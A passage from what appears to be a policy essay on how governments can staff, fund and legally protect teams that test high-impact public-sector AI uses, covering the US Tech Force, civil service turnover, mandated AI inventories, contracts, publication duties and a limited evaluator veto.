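The Trump administration's answer is the Tech Force, which has recruited early-career technologists for two-year stints since December 2025. By November 2026 about 500 were at work, against a goal of 1,000 for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, said the programme was "going really well". Only ten recruits had started by May, so the pace had picked up a great deal, but officials complained of lengthy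 onboarding.

Other American efforts follow the same pattern. The Office of Personnel Management told agencies in August to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans, and wants at least a third of outside hires to be early in their careers (Newhouse, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*, 2026). A Treasury unit has started looking for technology staff again after broad workforce cuts (FedScoop, *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent*, 2026). Young engineers can run tests very well, but it is harder for someone in a first job to tell a department's deputy head that a launch has to wait.

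Two-year terms are also a poor fit for evaluation. An evaluator would see at most eight quarterly retests of the letter sorter. A team of 20 would have to replace ten people a year, and if each post took nine months to fill after someone left, only about 14 or 15 would be occupied at any time. Recruiting before people leave would shorten the gap, but making it easier for them to stay would help more. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would give the fellows a quicker route to staying.

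Permanent staff leave much less often. Total turnover in the British civil service, including moves between departments, was 8.9 per cent in 2024–25, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. At that rate, a team of 20 would lose about two people a year. Turnover was 12.7 per cent the year before, however, and the institute suspects that recruitment freezes explain part of the fall. It attributes much of the normal turnover to officials having to change jobs to get a pay rise. Digital staff can already earn more each year without moving, and the institute wants to extend this to others. Evaluators need this more than most staff because it takes time to learn details such as why a broken boiler is urgent in January.

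### What survives a change of government

Langevin reports that the Biden administration recruited at least 200 AI experts in a hiring surge, and that many were easy to dismiss when the government changed because they were still on probation. The new administration also cut whole teams, including 18F and the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, and 317,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025. Langevin concludes that it is now difficult to tell where the remaining AI expertise is. A team hired in a hurry is the easiest to remove soon afterwards, so a government that expects to lose an election would do better to hire its evaluators gradually and on permanent terms.

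Rules set by memo are not much more durable. OMB's 2024 memo lasted just over a year before the next administration replaced it. Most of its safeguards survived, but Langevin notes that agencies no longer have to give the public notice in plain language or let people opt out of AI decisions about their rights. The inventory of AI uses has a firmer basis because Congress required it in a 2022 law, and both administrations have published one. Without it, outsiders could not have noticed that agencies were deleting entries about safeguards.

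Requiring something by law doesn't ensure that agencies do it. Langevin cites a 2023 study that found evidence for fewer than 40 per cent of the actions required by the main federal AI laws and orders, and nearly half of agencies had failed to publish a required inventory. A law also doesn't protect an office from a bad appointment. GAO's auditors found many of the gaps in agencies' AI records, and FedScoop reported that in November 2026 Democratic senators questioned the nominee to lead GAO about independence from the White House.

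Pahlka raises a different objection, that laws become more rigid as officials pass them down. A 1996 act required OMB to give general guidance on making government systems work together, and the guidance mentioned one component as an example. By the time the guidance reached the team building software for new GPS satellites, people believed the law required the component. The component broke the software, and nobody dared to remove it. A law on AI testing could go wrong in the same way if it prescribed 400 letters or a particular benchmark. It could safely require that someone independent of the project test each high-impact use before launch and after significant changes, and leave the method to the evaluators.

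Signed contracts are an underrated protection for testing. A new administration can easily withdraw the GSA clause on AI from future purchases, but the government keeps its right to test under existing contracts until they end or both sides agree to change them. An office can use that right only if it still has someone who can do the testing.

Funding is the easiest thing for a new government to take away quietly. The national AI centre's $10 million is one line in a budget, and the funding that Sweden plans for its AI workshop until 2030 still depends on a decision each year. Lawmakers could instead add the cost of testing, about $57,000 in the first year by the estimate above, to the cost of every high-impact use, which would leave no single line to cut. But each department would then save $57,000 by deciding that a use wasn't high-impact, so someone outside the department would need to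 check these classifications. A separate budget approved by the legislature for several years avoids that problem but is again exposed to a single cut.

A duty to publish costs little and is hard to evade unnoticed. The American centre published its reports voluntarily, so it missed no deadline when it stopped. If a law required the results for each high-impact use to be published within, say, 60 days of the test, a missing report would be newsworthy. Departments would need some exceptions for fraud checks and security tools, but these need not cover each group's error rates.

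Evaluators also need some power to refuse a launch. Few ministers would give them a final veto, and there is a good democratic argument against one, since voters can't remove an evaluator. British spending rules offer a compromise. If a department's top official thinks a minister's plan wastes public money, the official can ask for a written instruction to go ahead, which the government normally publishes. Under a similar rule, an evaluator's refusal would stand unless the head of the agency overruled it in a signed statement.
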